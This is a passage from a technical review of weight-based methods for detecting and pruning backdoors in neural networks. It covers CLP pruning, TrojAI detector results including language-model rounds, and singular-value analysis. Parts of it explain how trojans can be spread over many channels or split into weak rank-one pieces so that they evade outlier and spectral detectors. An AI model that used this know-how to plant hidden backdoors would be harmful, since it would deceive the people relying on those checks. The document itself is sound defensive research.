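The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. Zheng and colleagues treat everything between the image and one channel as a single function and bound its Lipschitz constant. For channel k of layer l, the bound is

$$\|w_k^{(l)}\|\;\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

where w holds the channel's own weights and σ is the spectral norm of each earlier layer. ReLU adds no factor because it never enlarges a difference.

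The bound can be much larger than a channel's true Lipschitz constant. Let A be the first layer, followed by ReLU and a second layer with rows (1, 2) and (2, −1). Both rows have length 2.24, so both channels have a bound of 2.24 × 6.71 = 15. The first channel's true Lipschitz constant is 14.87, but the second's is only 6.40, because it subtracts one neuron's response from the other's.

All channels in a layer share the same product over earlier layers, so CLP ignores it and compares only the channels' own norms. A 3 × 3 filter that reads 64 input channels has 576 weights. CLP arranges them as a 64 × 9 matrix and takes its spectral norm, which is much faster than an exact calculation for the whole convolution. This shortcut can underestimate the true sensitivity, so the result is best treated as a score for ranking channels. If A were such a filter, the shortcut would return 6.71, but an image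 patch proportional to A's weights would produce a response of 7.07 per unit of length.

### Batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation s and multiplies by a learned factor γ. CLP treats the convolution and normalisation as one linear layer, so it multiplies each filter's weights by γ/s before computing the norm. If two filters both have a norm of 1 and γ = 1, but s is 0.5 for one and 0.1 for the other, their norms after this scaling are 2 and 10.

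Without merging, the norms would mean very little, because doubling a filter's weights also doubles s and leaves the channel's output unchanged. Merging removes that arbitrary scale but not the ReLU rescaling described earlier, which can shift a large factor from one layer to the next.

Dividing by s may also produce harmless outliers. A channel that responds only to something rare in the training data varies little, so its s is small and its merged norm can be large. Such a channel may detect a trigger, or it may detect an unusual but legitimate pattern.

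### The outlier rule

In each layer, CLP computes the mean and standard deviation of the channel norms and removes every channel whose norm exceeds

$$\text{mean} + u \times \text{standard deviation}$$

Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

A layer might have 64 channels, of which 63 have norms with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and one has a norm of 2.0. Across all 64, the mean is 1.02 and the standard deviation is 0.16. The outlier therefore raises the cut-off for u = 3 from 1.30 to 1.49, but CLP still removes that channel.

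### Results of pruning

Zheng and colleagues tested seven attacks on each dataset with ResNet-18, usually poisoning 10% of the training data. The triggers included patches, blended images, slight warping and patterns that differ for every image. The table gives averages over the seven attacks.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | After | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.03% | 93.36% | 98.72% | 2.81% |
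| Tiny ImageNet | 63.43% | 62.39% | 97.47% | 1.89% |

CLP's worst results were attack success rates of 9.88% and 8.70%, both for an attack that generates a new trigger for each image. The best competing method on CIFAR-10 left an average attack success rate of 4.30% and needed 500 clean images, whereas CLP needed none and took 2.87 seconds on a CPU.

They also varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 10%, and attack success after pruning stayed at about 10% or less. The row labelled 1% in their results repeats the figures from the main experiment, which used 10%, so the 1% and 10% labels are probably swapped.

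The choice of u matters more. In tests of BadNets on ResNet, VGG and SENet networks of several depths, values between 3 and 4 generally worked. The best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work on the other architectures. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and so can't use it to choose u.

To explain why pruning worked, Zheng and colleagues ran the same images with and without the trigger through a ResNet-18 trojaned with BadNets and recorded how much each channel's output changed. Most channels with extreme changes also had abnormally high bounds. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) accept the correlation but point out that most channels react to the trigger at least a little. Any cut-off between clean and trojaned channels is therefore partly arbitrary.

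### Do clean models have such channels too?

A method's success at removing trojans is only indirect evidence that it can detect them. A repair tool can delete several harmless channels along with the one responsible for the trojan, because a large network usually tolerates the loss. A detector that treats each of those harmless channels as evidence of a trojan will flag clean models. Zheng and colleagues report no test on clean models, so their results give no false-alarm rate.

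ResNet-18 has 4,800 convolutional channels. If the norms in every layer were normally distributed, about 0.13% of them would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold of u = 3 would flag about six channels in a clean network. A threshold of u = 5 would almost never flag any. But real norms need not be normally distributed, and outliers like the rarely active channels described above would add to the count.

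Tajalli and colleagues give the most useful comparison with clean models. They trained ResNet-18 networks on four datasets and recorded the largest channel bound in each. The poisoning attacks in the table use the higher of the two poisoning rates tested.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.09 | 4.92 | 4.19 | 5.31 |
| BadNets | 6.59 | 4.64 | 4.52 | 6.22 |
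| Blend | 6.49 | 4.73 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| BppAttack | 9.42 | 8.76 | 7.90 | 8.82 |
| Grond | 3.60 | 3.78 | 4.33 | 3.14 |
| DFBA | 17.8 | 17.7 | 21.17 | 18.7 |

DFBA, which edits a finished network so that the trojan runs through a single channel in each layer, stands out everywhere. BppAttack, which uses a faint trigger, also stands out at this poisoning rate. BadNets and Blend are hard to tell from the clean model. The largest bound was higher than in the clean model for the same dataset in 56 of the study's 76 trojaned models, lower in 19 and equal in one. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74, which is very rough because the study had only one clean model per dataset.

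The largest bound also varies between training runs, typically by 16.6% when Tajalli and colleagues trained four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. If clean models vary as much, the clean value of 6.09 has a standard deviation of about 1, twice the gap between it and the BadNets value. The bound's ranking of the four attacks under one seed was practically unrelated to its ranking under another.

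The values also depend on architecture. A clean VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 had a largest bound of 7.75, higher than in many trojaned ResNet-18 models, so a fixed threshold would not work for both architectures. CLP's rule avoids some of this problem by comparing each channel with others in its layer, and a network's largest bound does not show how far that channel is from the others. Even so, these figures give little reason to expect clean networks to lack high-norm channels. Tajalli and colleagues warn that a high-gain channel can be unrelated to the trigger. Norms from many layers may still be useful together as inputs to a trained classifier.

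### Failures in a later benchmark

Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, ran CLP against twelve existing attacks on CIFAR-10. CLP cut attack success below 10% for nine of them, which supports the original claim for many common trojans. But on ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes, six of eight existing attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time. The table shows some of the successes and failures, including two on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

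| Dataset and attack | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BppAttack | 94.19% → 93.37% | 99.93% → 1.89% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 93.13% → 88.99% | 100% → 49.02% |
| CIFAR-10, Narcissus | 93.58% → 93.19% | 99.64% → 97.82% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 92.74% → 92.49% | 99.67% → 99.62% |
| ImageNet200, BadNets | 80.65% → 70.74% | 91.03% → 64.86% |
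| ImageNet200, WaNet | 81.24% → 77.18% | 99.97% → 99.78% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 97.19% → 96.38% | 100% → 0.47% |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 98.69% → 90.14% | 99.77% → 18.14% |

The WaNet result on ImageNet200 is the strongest evidence against detecting trojans this way. CLP removed channels that the network needed to classify ordinary photographs and left the trojan almost untouched. A detector based on the same outliers might have flagged this model correctly, but only by coincidence, since the outlying channels had little to do with the trojan.

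The BadNets result on CIFAR-10 is also troubling, because the attack is old and simple, and Zheng and colleagues had reduced its success to 1.38% on the same architecture. Xu and Koffas poisoned 5% of the data instead of 10%, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because attack success fell to 6.42% at the 5% rate in the earlier experiments. Xu and Koffas also trained for 200 epochs instead of 150, which may have shifted the norms relative to the cut-off.

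Trigger size may explain some of CLP's failures. CLP barely affects Narcissus, whose large trigger needs little amplification, but removes BppAttack, whose faint trigger needs a lot. Size can't be the only factor, because the triggers of Blend and Adap-Blend are almost equally large on CIFAR-10, yet CLP cut Blend's success rate to 0.54% and left Adap-Blend's at 99.62%. Adap-Blend weakens the association between trigger and target class during training, for instance by giving some triggered images their correct labels.

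### Trojans spread over many channels

The outlier rule works only when a few channels carry most of the trojan's extra signal. In the layer of 64 channels above, the trojan raised one norm from 1.0 to 2.0. If it instead raised sixteen norms by 0.0625 each, the total extra signal would be the same, provided that the extra weight in each channel responds to the trigger and the next layer adds the sixteen outputs equally. The affected norms would average 1.06, far below the new cut-off of 1.33 and well within the spread of ordinary channels. Lowering u enough to catch them would remove a large part of the layer.

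Xu and Koffas designed Grond, an attack that keeps the trojan from concentrating in a few channels. After CLP pruning, the attack still succeeded on 87.89% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 93.83% of triggered ImageNet200 images, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

Grond may lower a model's largest channel bound instead of raising it. On CIFAR-10, the Grond model's largest bound was well below the clean model's. Tajalli and colleagues retrained the Grond model and found values between 3.44 and 4.60 over 15 runs, while the lowest value among 28 models trojaned by other attacks was 6.04. A test that also flagged unusually low values might catch Grond on CIFAR-10, but it would not on Tiny ImageNet, where Grond's 4.33 is close to the clean model's 4.19. Nobody has shown how often clean training produces equally low values.

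### Refinements that need more information

Tajalli and colleagues propose multiplying each channel's bound by a measure of how much more the channel reacts to the trigger than the same channel in a clean network. The average of this product over the last convolutional layer varied by only 6.9% between seeds, and their four attacks always ranked in the same order. But computing it requires the trigger and a clean model trained on the same data, so a buyer can't use it.

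Other repair methods need only some clean images. Dunnett and colleagues describe FT-SAM as starting from a similar correlation between weight norms and reactions to the trigger, but it retrains the network instead of deleting channels. In Xu and Koffas's benchmark, FT-SAM cut WaNet's attack success rate on ImageNet200 to 0.66%, compared with 99.78% after CLP. This is again evidence about removal rather than detection, since FT-SAM changes the weights without determining whether the model was trojaned.

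BNP, another pruning method in the survey, compares the mean and standard deviation that batch normalisation stored during training with the values that clean images produce. Poisoned training images influence the stored values, so a mismatch is more directly connected to the trojan than a large norm is. Dunnett and colleagues caution that the published illustration of this mismatch covers only one filter, so it is unclear how well the mismatch separates the channels in every layer.

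## Layer statistics fed to a trained classifier

The largest channel norm is a weak signal on its own, but a trained classifier can combine it with hundreds of other measurements. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), a TrojAI contractor, built its detectors this way. According to Reese and colleagues, its pipeline computes simple statistics for each layer of a network and passes them to gradient-boosted trees or a random forest trained on models known to be clean or trojaned. The pipeline doesn't run the network, so ICSI could use much the same design for malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models.

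### The statistics

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Minimum, maximum | The most extreme weights |
| Mean, median | The centre of the distribution |
| Variance, standard deviation | The spread around the mean |
| Skewness | Whether one tail is longer than the other |
| Kurtosis | How much a few extreme weights dominate the spread |
| L1, Frobenius and nuclear norms | The overall size of the matrix: the sum of absolute weights, the root of the summed squares, and the sum of singular values |
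| Stable rank | Roughly how many directions carry the matrix's strength |
| Entropy | How evenly the weights fill the bins of a histogram |

The list also includes the matrix's rank, its condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) and the largest singular values themselves.

Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. It equals 1 when the matrix stretches only one direction and rises as the stretching spreads over more directions. Reese and colleagues write the denominator as an L2 norm, which they define by the same formula as the Frobenius norm. That would make the stable rank of every matrix 1, so ICSI almost certainly used the usual definition.

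ICSI computes these numbers either for a whole layer or for each channel separately. Whole-layer features are fewer. Per-channel features can show a change that the rest of the layer would mask, but they bring back the problem of neuron order, because channel 12 in one network need not correspond to channel 12 in another. The red, green and blue inputs of an image classifier's first layer are an exception because their order is fixed.

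### Which features react to a change

Take a layer with three inputs and two neurons:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&-2\\-1&2&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares it with two altered versions. In one, the first weight increases from 3 to 9. In the other, all six weights increase by 1, so both changes add 6 in total.

| Feature | Original | One weight raised by 6 | Six weights raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
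| Median | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 2.16 | 3.96 | 2.16 |
| Kurtosis | 1.50 | 3.02 | 1.50 |
| Stable rank | 1.47 | 1.16 | 1.31 |

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the weights' distances from their mean, divided by the squared variance. The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to one distant weight, so it doubles in the second column. The median doesn't change there, because the enlarged weight was already the highest. When all six weights shift together, the median changes, but the standard deviation and kurtosis stay the same. The mean rises from 0 to 1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

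A decision tree can use this difference by testing thresholds in turn. It might flag a model if the kurtosis of layer 3 is above 2.5, and otherwise check whether the median is above 0.5. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the earlier trees' errors. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees grown on random samples of the data.

### Many features and few models

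Flexible classifiers like these are risky when the labelled set is small. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists 120 training models for Round 12, a malware round, and half of them are trojaned. With this many models, a feature unrelated to trojans will have an AUC near 0.5, but chance moves it up or down by about 0.05.

Suppose a developer computes 15 statistics for each of 20 layers, giving 300 features. If all the features were useless and independent, the best one would still reach an AUC of about 0.66 on the training models by chance. Computing the same statistics for each of the 4,800 convolutional channels in a ResNet-18 would give 72,000 features, and the best one would reach about 0.73. Real features are strongly correlated, so the best AUC by chance would probably be somewhat lower.

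ICSI kept only the most informative weights and tensors, which reduces computation. But choosing features by their scores on the training models also favours features that scored well by chance.

### Histograms instead of summary numbers

Perspecta-IUB, a team from the contractor Peraton (formerly Perspecta) and Indiana University Bloomington, used more information about the weight distribution. For each weight tensor, it recorded the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation, along with histograms of the raw weights and their absolute values. The raw histogram shows a shift towards positive or negative weights, and the absolute one shows whether large weights of either sign have become more common. For convolutional layers, the team also used the largest singular values.

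If a histogram's 100 bins cover the range from a layer's smallest weight to its largest, a single outlier changes the whole histogram. Weights between −0.1 and 0.1 would normally fill all 100 bins, but one weight of 0.5 stretches the range so that the others fit into 33. With fixed bins, the outlier only adds one count to the last bin, and its exact size is lost unless the maximum is also a feature.

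Perspecta-IUB tried a small neural network and two existing time-series methods, InceptionTime and ROCKET. Both methods slide filters along a sequence, so they can detect a bump that spans neighbouring bins, whereas a decision tree treats every bin as a separate feature. ROCKET uses random filters and trains only a linear classifier on their outputs, which makes it very fast. Reese and colleagues describe these features without giving scores, so there is no direct comparison with ICSI's.

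SRI International, another contractor, trained a classifier on 100-bin histograms of the weights and eigenvalues from each layer. SRI designed the classifier to ignore the order of the layers, hoping it would work on unfamiliar architectures. On Round 14, a reinforcement-learning round, its AUC of 0.98 almost matched ICSI's 0.99. On the PDF-malware models of Round 12, it scored only 0.67, against ICSI's 0.99. SRI suspected that ignoring layer order was too strong an assumption, or that the histograms held too little information. A version that learned from the raw weights, also ignoring layer order, reached 0.80 on Round 12, which suggests that the histograms were at least part of the problem.

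### ICSI's results for Rounds 12 to 18

The runtimes in the table are totals for all the models that ICSI's detector evaluated in a round.

| Round | Task | AUC | Cross-entropy | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware in PDF files | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
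| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Malware in Android apps | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | Malware in network traffic | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

Five of the seven AUCs are 0.95 or higher, on tasks that have little in common. Object detection was the slowest round and one of the two failures. It took 34 hours because ICSI extracted many features and computed eigenvalues for many tensors. Reese and colleagues list another detector with an AUC of 0.93 on the same round, so the models could be classified. The unusually diverse triggers in Round 13 might have made weight signatures inconsistent, though SRI proposed this diversity to explain the failure of a different detector, which examined gradients.

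Cross-entropy varies much more than AUC, which Reese and colleagues attribute to occasional errors made with high confidence. For example, suppose a test set has 50 trojaned and 50 clean models. The detector gives 98 of them a probability of 0.95 for the correct answer, but gives two trojaned models a trojan probability of only 0.01. These two rank below all 50 clean models, so 100 of the 2,500 pairs of trojaned and clean models are in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.96. The cross-entropy is 0.14, and the two errors account for about two-thirds of it.

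If the detector had given those two models a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the AUC would still be 0.96, because they were already ranked lowest. The cross-entropy would rise to 0.23, the value in Round 16. Boosted trees easily produce such extreme probabilities when they separate their training models perfectly, and they produce equally extreme ones for new models that they misclassify.

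In Round 18, the cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 a detector would get by always answering 0.5. The AUC shows that the ranking was also poor, so calibration was not the only problem. In Round 13, the cross-entropy was only slightly better than 0.69.

The Round 15 figures are odd in the other direction. If the test set had equal numbers of clean and trojaned models, an AUC of 0.95 would be hard to reconcile with a cross-entropy much below 0.10, even with ideal calibration. The set may have been unbalanced, or the two numbers may come from different submissions.

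### What changed between the malware rounds

The results table lists Rounds 12, 17 and 18 as "Malware Detection" I, II and III, but the rounds used quite different networks. Judging by the order of datasets in NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation*, Round 17 is the Android round of November 2023 and Round 18 is the network-traffic round of February 2024. A second network-traffic dataset followed in March 2024. Reese and colleagues number the next language-model round 19, so "Round 18" could refer to either network-traffic dataset.

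| | Round 12 | Round 17 | Round 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 135 measurements of a PDF file | A reduced list of yes-or-no features of an Android app | The first 784 bytes of a network session, as a 28 × 28 image |
| Network | Feed-forward, 2 to 7 layers | Simple feed-forward | ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 |
| Where the trigger goes | 3 to 30 influential measurements | Hardware and permission entries in the app's manifest | The data portion of network packets |
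| ICSI's AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The attack method barely changed from round to round. The test team used SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input feature contributes to a prediction, to find influential features, then set some of them to unusually common or rare values in harmless training examples without changing the labels. The network learned to associate those values with harmless files or traffic, so an attacker could later add them to malware to evade detection.

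The biggest change was from small feed-forward networks to deep convolutional ones. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) confirms that the February dataset contains only ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 models. The March set used the same architectures, attacks and source data, but its packets had randomised hardware and internet addresses so that the classifiers could not rely on them. Confusing the two sets therefore doesn't affect the comparison of architectures.

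Reese and colleagues do not explain the drop when they present the score. The architecture is a plausible cause, but the input data and the possible triggers changed at the same time. ICSI's features may have changed too. Its detector took less time on Round 18 than on any other round, even though a ResNet has many more weights to process than a small feed-forward network. It may have used fewer features or fewer models.

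Deliberate attempts to make rounds hard don't explain the pattern. NIST tried to make the Android round hard and tested existing detectors on its models beforehand. The best of these detectors, which used gradients, had an AUC of 0.87 overall and 0.62 on one type of attack. ICSI's detector had an AUC of 0.99 on that round.

### Why size might matter

ICSI attributes weaker results on larger models to the fact that a large network can produce the trojan's effect through many small weight changes, while a small network needs a few large ones. A simplified layer illustrates the effect on the features. Suppose a trigger sets all n inputs of a neuron to 1, and the trojan needs to raise that neuron's output by 3. The attacker spreads the increase equally over the neuron's weights. Ordinary weights are random with a standard deviation of 1/√n, a common scale for initial weights.

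| | 100 neurons, 100 inputs each | 10,000 neurons, 10,000 inputs each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of ordinary weights | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Change to each weight of the trojaned neuron | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| That change in standard deviations | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Shift in the neuron's average weight, in standard errors | 3 | 3 |
| Shift in the whole layer's average weight, in standard errors | 0.3 | 0.03 |

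The standard error is the amount by which an average typically varies by chance. In the large layer, each change is ten times harder to notice, and so is the shift in the layer-wide average. The trojaned neuron's own average is just as unusual as before, which favors measuring neurons or channels separately. But the trojaned neuron isn't known in advance. Among 10,000 clean neurons, about 13 would exceed three standard errors by chance, while a layer of 100 would usually have none.

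Reese and colleagues add that detection depends on the difficulty of the network's task. A network that needs nearly all its capacity for its ordinary task has little room for a trojan, so the extra pattern is more likely to stand out. A large network with an easy task has many weights that contribute little, and small changes to them look like normal variation. The Round 18 models fit that description because they were networks designed for photographs but used on tiny images of network traffic.

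### The model-size experiment and its confounds

ICSI tested how model size affects detection accuracy, keeping the dataset and trigger type fixed. Accuracy fell as the models grew. Reese and colleagues call the trend plausible but advise caution because other things changed along with size.

A larger network usually has more layers and channels, so the pipeline extracts more features from it. The classifier then needs more labelled models to tell useful features from those that match the labels by chance. Without them, its accuracy can fall even if the trojan leaves an equally strong trace. Reese and colleagues suggest that trojans may leave clearer signals in ResNet-like networks than in VGG-like ones, so comparing sizes across families would mix the effects of size and architecture. A cleaner test of size would widen the layers of a single architecture while keeping the number of layers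 and layer-wide features constant.

ICSI's own results don't follow model size closely either. The question-answering language models of Round 15 are far larger than the malware networks of Round 12, yet ICSI's AUC on them was 0.95. NIST built many of its language models by fine-tuning public ones, and a shared starting point makes changes in the weights easier to find. That can't be the whole explanation, because the object-detection rounds also used pre-trained models, and ICSI's AUC in one of them, Round 13, was only 0.75.

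Another experiment by the test team on Round 15 found that a trojan that often fails can be almost as detectable as one that works. NIST had accepted trojaned models only if they scored above 0.75 on a measure of how reliably the trigger produced the attacker's answer. The team later ran all the submitted detectors, some of which used methods other than weight analysis, on rejected models, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. One possible reason is that detectors respond to traces of poisoned training that remain even when the model has learned the trigger badly.

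### The programme's verdict on large models

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models for which a reference set is available. In their executive summary they write that its performance degrades significantly on large, complex architectures, where the trojan's signature becomes statistically insignificant. In the closing chapter they write, more cautiously, that performance "seems to degrade" with model size and when there is little data for training the detector.

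The cautious version fits the ICSI evidence better. ICSI's table ends at Round 18, just before the rounds with large language models, so it has no results for networks with billions of weights. The training sets also shrank as the models grew. If six of the twelve training models in the 2024 language-model round were trojaned, a feature unrelated to trojans would have about a 0.2% chance of separating the two groups perfectly. Among 1,000 independent features of this kind, a developer could expect about two to do so. A classifier trained on those twelve models could therefore fail on new ones even if the trojans had left a usable trace.

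The practical conclusion for a buyer is much the same, because nobody is likely to have hundreds of trojaned copies of a very large model to train a detector on. Reese and colleagues also warn that shrinking a model by removing weights (pruning) or storing them less precisely (quantisation) can change the weight distribution in ways that resemble or hide a trojan. A detector trained on uncompressed models could therefore misclassify a compressed one.

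### Two histograms that looked the same

In *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019), Ji, Liu and colleagues gave early evidence against using weight statistics to detect trojans. They put a trojan into a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A second network turned any target image into a small trigger patch, so the attacker could choose a new target class for each attack. The patch produced the chosen class 50.27% of the time, while ordinary accuracy fell from 73.37% to 72.38%.

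Ji and colleagues plotted a histogram of the weights in each layer before and after the attack. The pairs looked almost identical, and they concluded that statistical analysis could not detect the trojan. One clean and one trojaned network are too few to support that conclusion. They had also started from the clean network's weights and adjusted them with a small learning rate, which made a close match likely.

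As with the code models, a reader looking at the plots can miss changes that a computed statistic would show clearly. The largest convolutional layers in VGG16 have about 2.36 million weights each. Suppose the weights of such a layer are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, and an attacker raises ten of them to 0.5. In a histogram with bins 0.002 wide, the tallest bar represents about 94,000 weights, so a bar of ten would be invisible. The standard deviation would rise by only 0.13%, but the maximum would jump from about 0.1 to 0.5 and the kurtosis would rise from 3 to about 4.6.

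A single pair of models can't show whether a kurtosis of 4.6 is suspicious, because that depends on how much kurtosis varies among clean networks. Ji and colleagues may still be right about their own trojan, since training can spread its effect over many weights instead of ten, but they didn't report the statistics that would settle the question. They also found that the attack reduced accuracy less on VGG16 than on ResNet50 or MobileNet-V2, and succeeded more often on VGG16. They attribute this to VGG16's greater redundancy, which is consistent with ICSI's account, although the three networks differ in design as well as size.

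Even an exact histogram leaves out where each weight is. These two matrices contain the same four numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices have identical histograms, means, variances and kurtoses. The first has singular values of 2.83 and 0, because both inputs feed the same neuron and the other neuron receives nothing. The second has singular values of 2 and 2. A trojan that changed only the arrangement of the weights would leave every order-independent statistic in ICSI's list unchanged, and could be detected only from features computed from the matrix as a whole.

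## Singular values and eigenvalue spectra

The two matrices above contain the same four numbers, but their singular values differ because singular values also depend on how the weights are arranged in rows and columns. Singular values can therefore reveal a coordinated change to the weights that barely affects their histogram.

### Splitting a matrix into patterns

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

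$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one input pattern v and produces one output pattern u, and the singular value σ sets how strong the response is. All patterns have length 1. The input patterns are at right angles to each other, and so are the output patterns. The matrix with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0) has only one piece with a non-zero singular value, which is 2.83. Its input pattern is (0.71, 0.71) and its output pattern is (1, 0).

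A trojan has to map features of the trigger to features of the target class somewhere in the network. If training does this by adding a large rank-one term to a layer's weight matrix, the largest singular value can rise even though no single weight changes much.

The empirical spectral density is the distribution of a matrix's singular values, usually drawn as a histogram. Many researchers instead plot the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W when W has at least as many rows as columns. Reese and colleagues use the two terms almost interchangeably.

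### Flattening a convolution

Computing a convolutional layer's singular values requires flattening its weights into a matrix, and the values depend on how the weights are arranged. Suppose a layer has two input channels and two filters, each two pixels wide. Both filters have a weight of 1 on the left pixel of channel 1 and the right pixel of channel 2, and 0 elsewhere.

| Arrangement | Rows | Singular values |
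|---|---|---|
| One row per filter | (1, 0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2, 0 |
| One row per input channel | (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1.41, 1.41 |

The second singular value is 0 when the matrix has one row per filter, because the filters are identical. When it has one row per channel instead, the rows are orthogonal and the two singular values are equal. Both matrices have the same weight mean, kurtosis and histogram.

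The number of singular values also depends on how the weights are flattened. A layer with 64 filters of size 3 × 3 and 64 input channels can become a 64 × 576 matrix with 64 singular values or a 192 × 192 matrix with 192. A developer can choose either but has to use the same one for every model, and two teams' spectra are comparable only if they flattened the weights the same way.

### Why neuron order doesn't matter

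Reordering the neurons in a layer reorders the rows of its matrix and the columns of the next layer's matrix. This shuffles the entries of the patterns u and v but doesn't change their lengths or the angles between them, so every singular value stays the same. Moving individual weights, rather than whole rows or columns, generally changes the singular values but not the histogram of the weights.

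However, a list of singular values leaves out the patterns themselves. If an attacker redirected an existing strong piece from one output pattern to another, the network would behave differently but the spectrum could stay the same. Rescaling ReLU neurons, as in the earlier two-neuron example, changes the spectrum without changing the network's behaviour.

### When one added pattern becomes visible

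Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out when an added piece stands out from random weights. Take a square matrix with n rows whose entries are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Adding one piece of strength θ changes its rank by at most one, so mathematicians call it a rank-one change. As n grows, the largest singular value approaches

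$$\begin{cases}\theta+\dfrac{1}{\theta} & \text{if }\theta>1\\[4pt] 2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For a 100 × 100 matrix, the required standard deviation is 0.1. The last column of the table gives the squared overlap between the planted output pattern and the one the decomposition finds, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Strength of the change | Largest singular value | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
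| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

The random matrix's largest singular value is near 2. A change of strength 2 produces an outlier near 2.5. If the strength is below 1, no outlier appears and the change's pattern can't be recovered from the largest singular value.

A change of strength 2, if spread evenly over the matrix, moves each weight up or down by 0.02, a fifth of the weights' standard deviation. That standard deviation rises only from 0.100 to 0.102, so a histogram of the weights would look almost the same.

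Such a change can still produce an outlier in a large matrix. In a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.01, the threshold is still 1, and a change of strength 2 exceeds it while moving each weight by only a fiftieth of a standard deviation. But in a wide layer, a weaker change may be enough to implant a trojan. In the earlier example of a trigger that sets all of a neuron's inputs to 1, the change had a strength of 0.3 in the layer with 100 inputs and 0.03 in the layer with 10,000. Neither would produce an outlier, although the trojaned neuron's average weight was three standard errors too high in both layers.

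An attacker could also split a change into smaller pieces, because the theorem applies the threshold to each piece separately. Five pieces of strength 0.89 would leave no outlier, even though together they alter the weights as much as one piece of strength 2.

### Trained weights are not random

All of this is idealised, because training adds strong patterns to clean networks too. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney argued that large, well-trained networks often have heavy-tailed spectra. Their eigenvalues thin out gradually, roughly following a power law, instead of stopping at a sharp edge. If the density falls as the inverse cube of the eigenvalue, for instance, a quarter as many eigenvalues lie above 20 as above 10.

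Suppose the largest singular values of a clean trained layer are 6.1, 4.4, 3.5, 3.0, 2.7 and 2.4. A trojan that added another at 2.5 would be impossible to spot in that list. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's theorem also assumes that the spectrum has a finite upper edge, which an ideal power-law spectrum lacks. A developer therefore has to learn from clean models what an ordinary spectrum looks like.

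ICSI's TrojAI team, which included Mahoney, and Perspecta-IUB both used singular values among their features, but neither team's published scores separate the singular values' contribution from that of the other features.

### SRI's order-blind classifiers

SRI's researchers observed that an attacker can reorder neurons at will, so they wanted a classifier that could learn from more than a weight matrix's eigenvalues without depending on neuron order.

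The method was to work out which coefficients of a function have to be equal. A general quadratic function of three numbers has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the numbers themselves and nine for their products. If the output must not depend on the order of the numbers, the three linear coefficients have to be equal, the squares have to share one coefficient and the mixed products another. This leaves four free coefficients, and a function with a thousand inputs would also have four.

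One of the basic operations in SRI's network is the product XXᵀX, where X is a matrix whose rows and columns can both be reordered. The singular values of XXᵀX are the cubes of those of X, so strong patterns stand out more. For example, singular values of 2.5 and 2.0 become 15.6 and 8.0. A network built from such products can compute spectral features itself and combine them with others.

Applying this to raw weights takes a lot of memory. For ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, the intermediate results did not fit on a 24 GB graphics card, so SRI tried it only on the small PDF-malware networks. Elsewhere, SRI used the 100-bin histograms described earlier, again ignoring the order of the layers.

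The table shows the AUCs of SRI's leaderboard entries. Some of the entries used gradients instead of the weights themselves.

| Task and date of the models | Weight and eigenvalue histograms | Raw weights | Gradient histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | | |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.88 | | |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.68 | | 0.90 |
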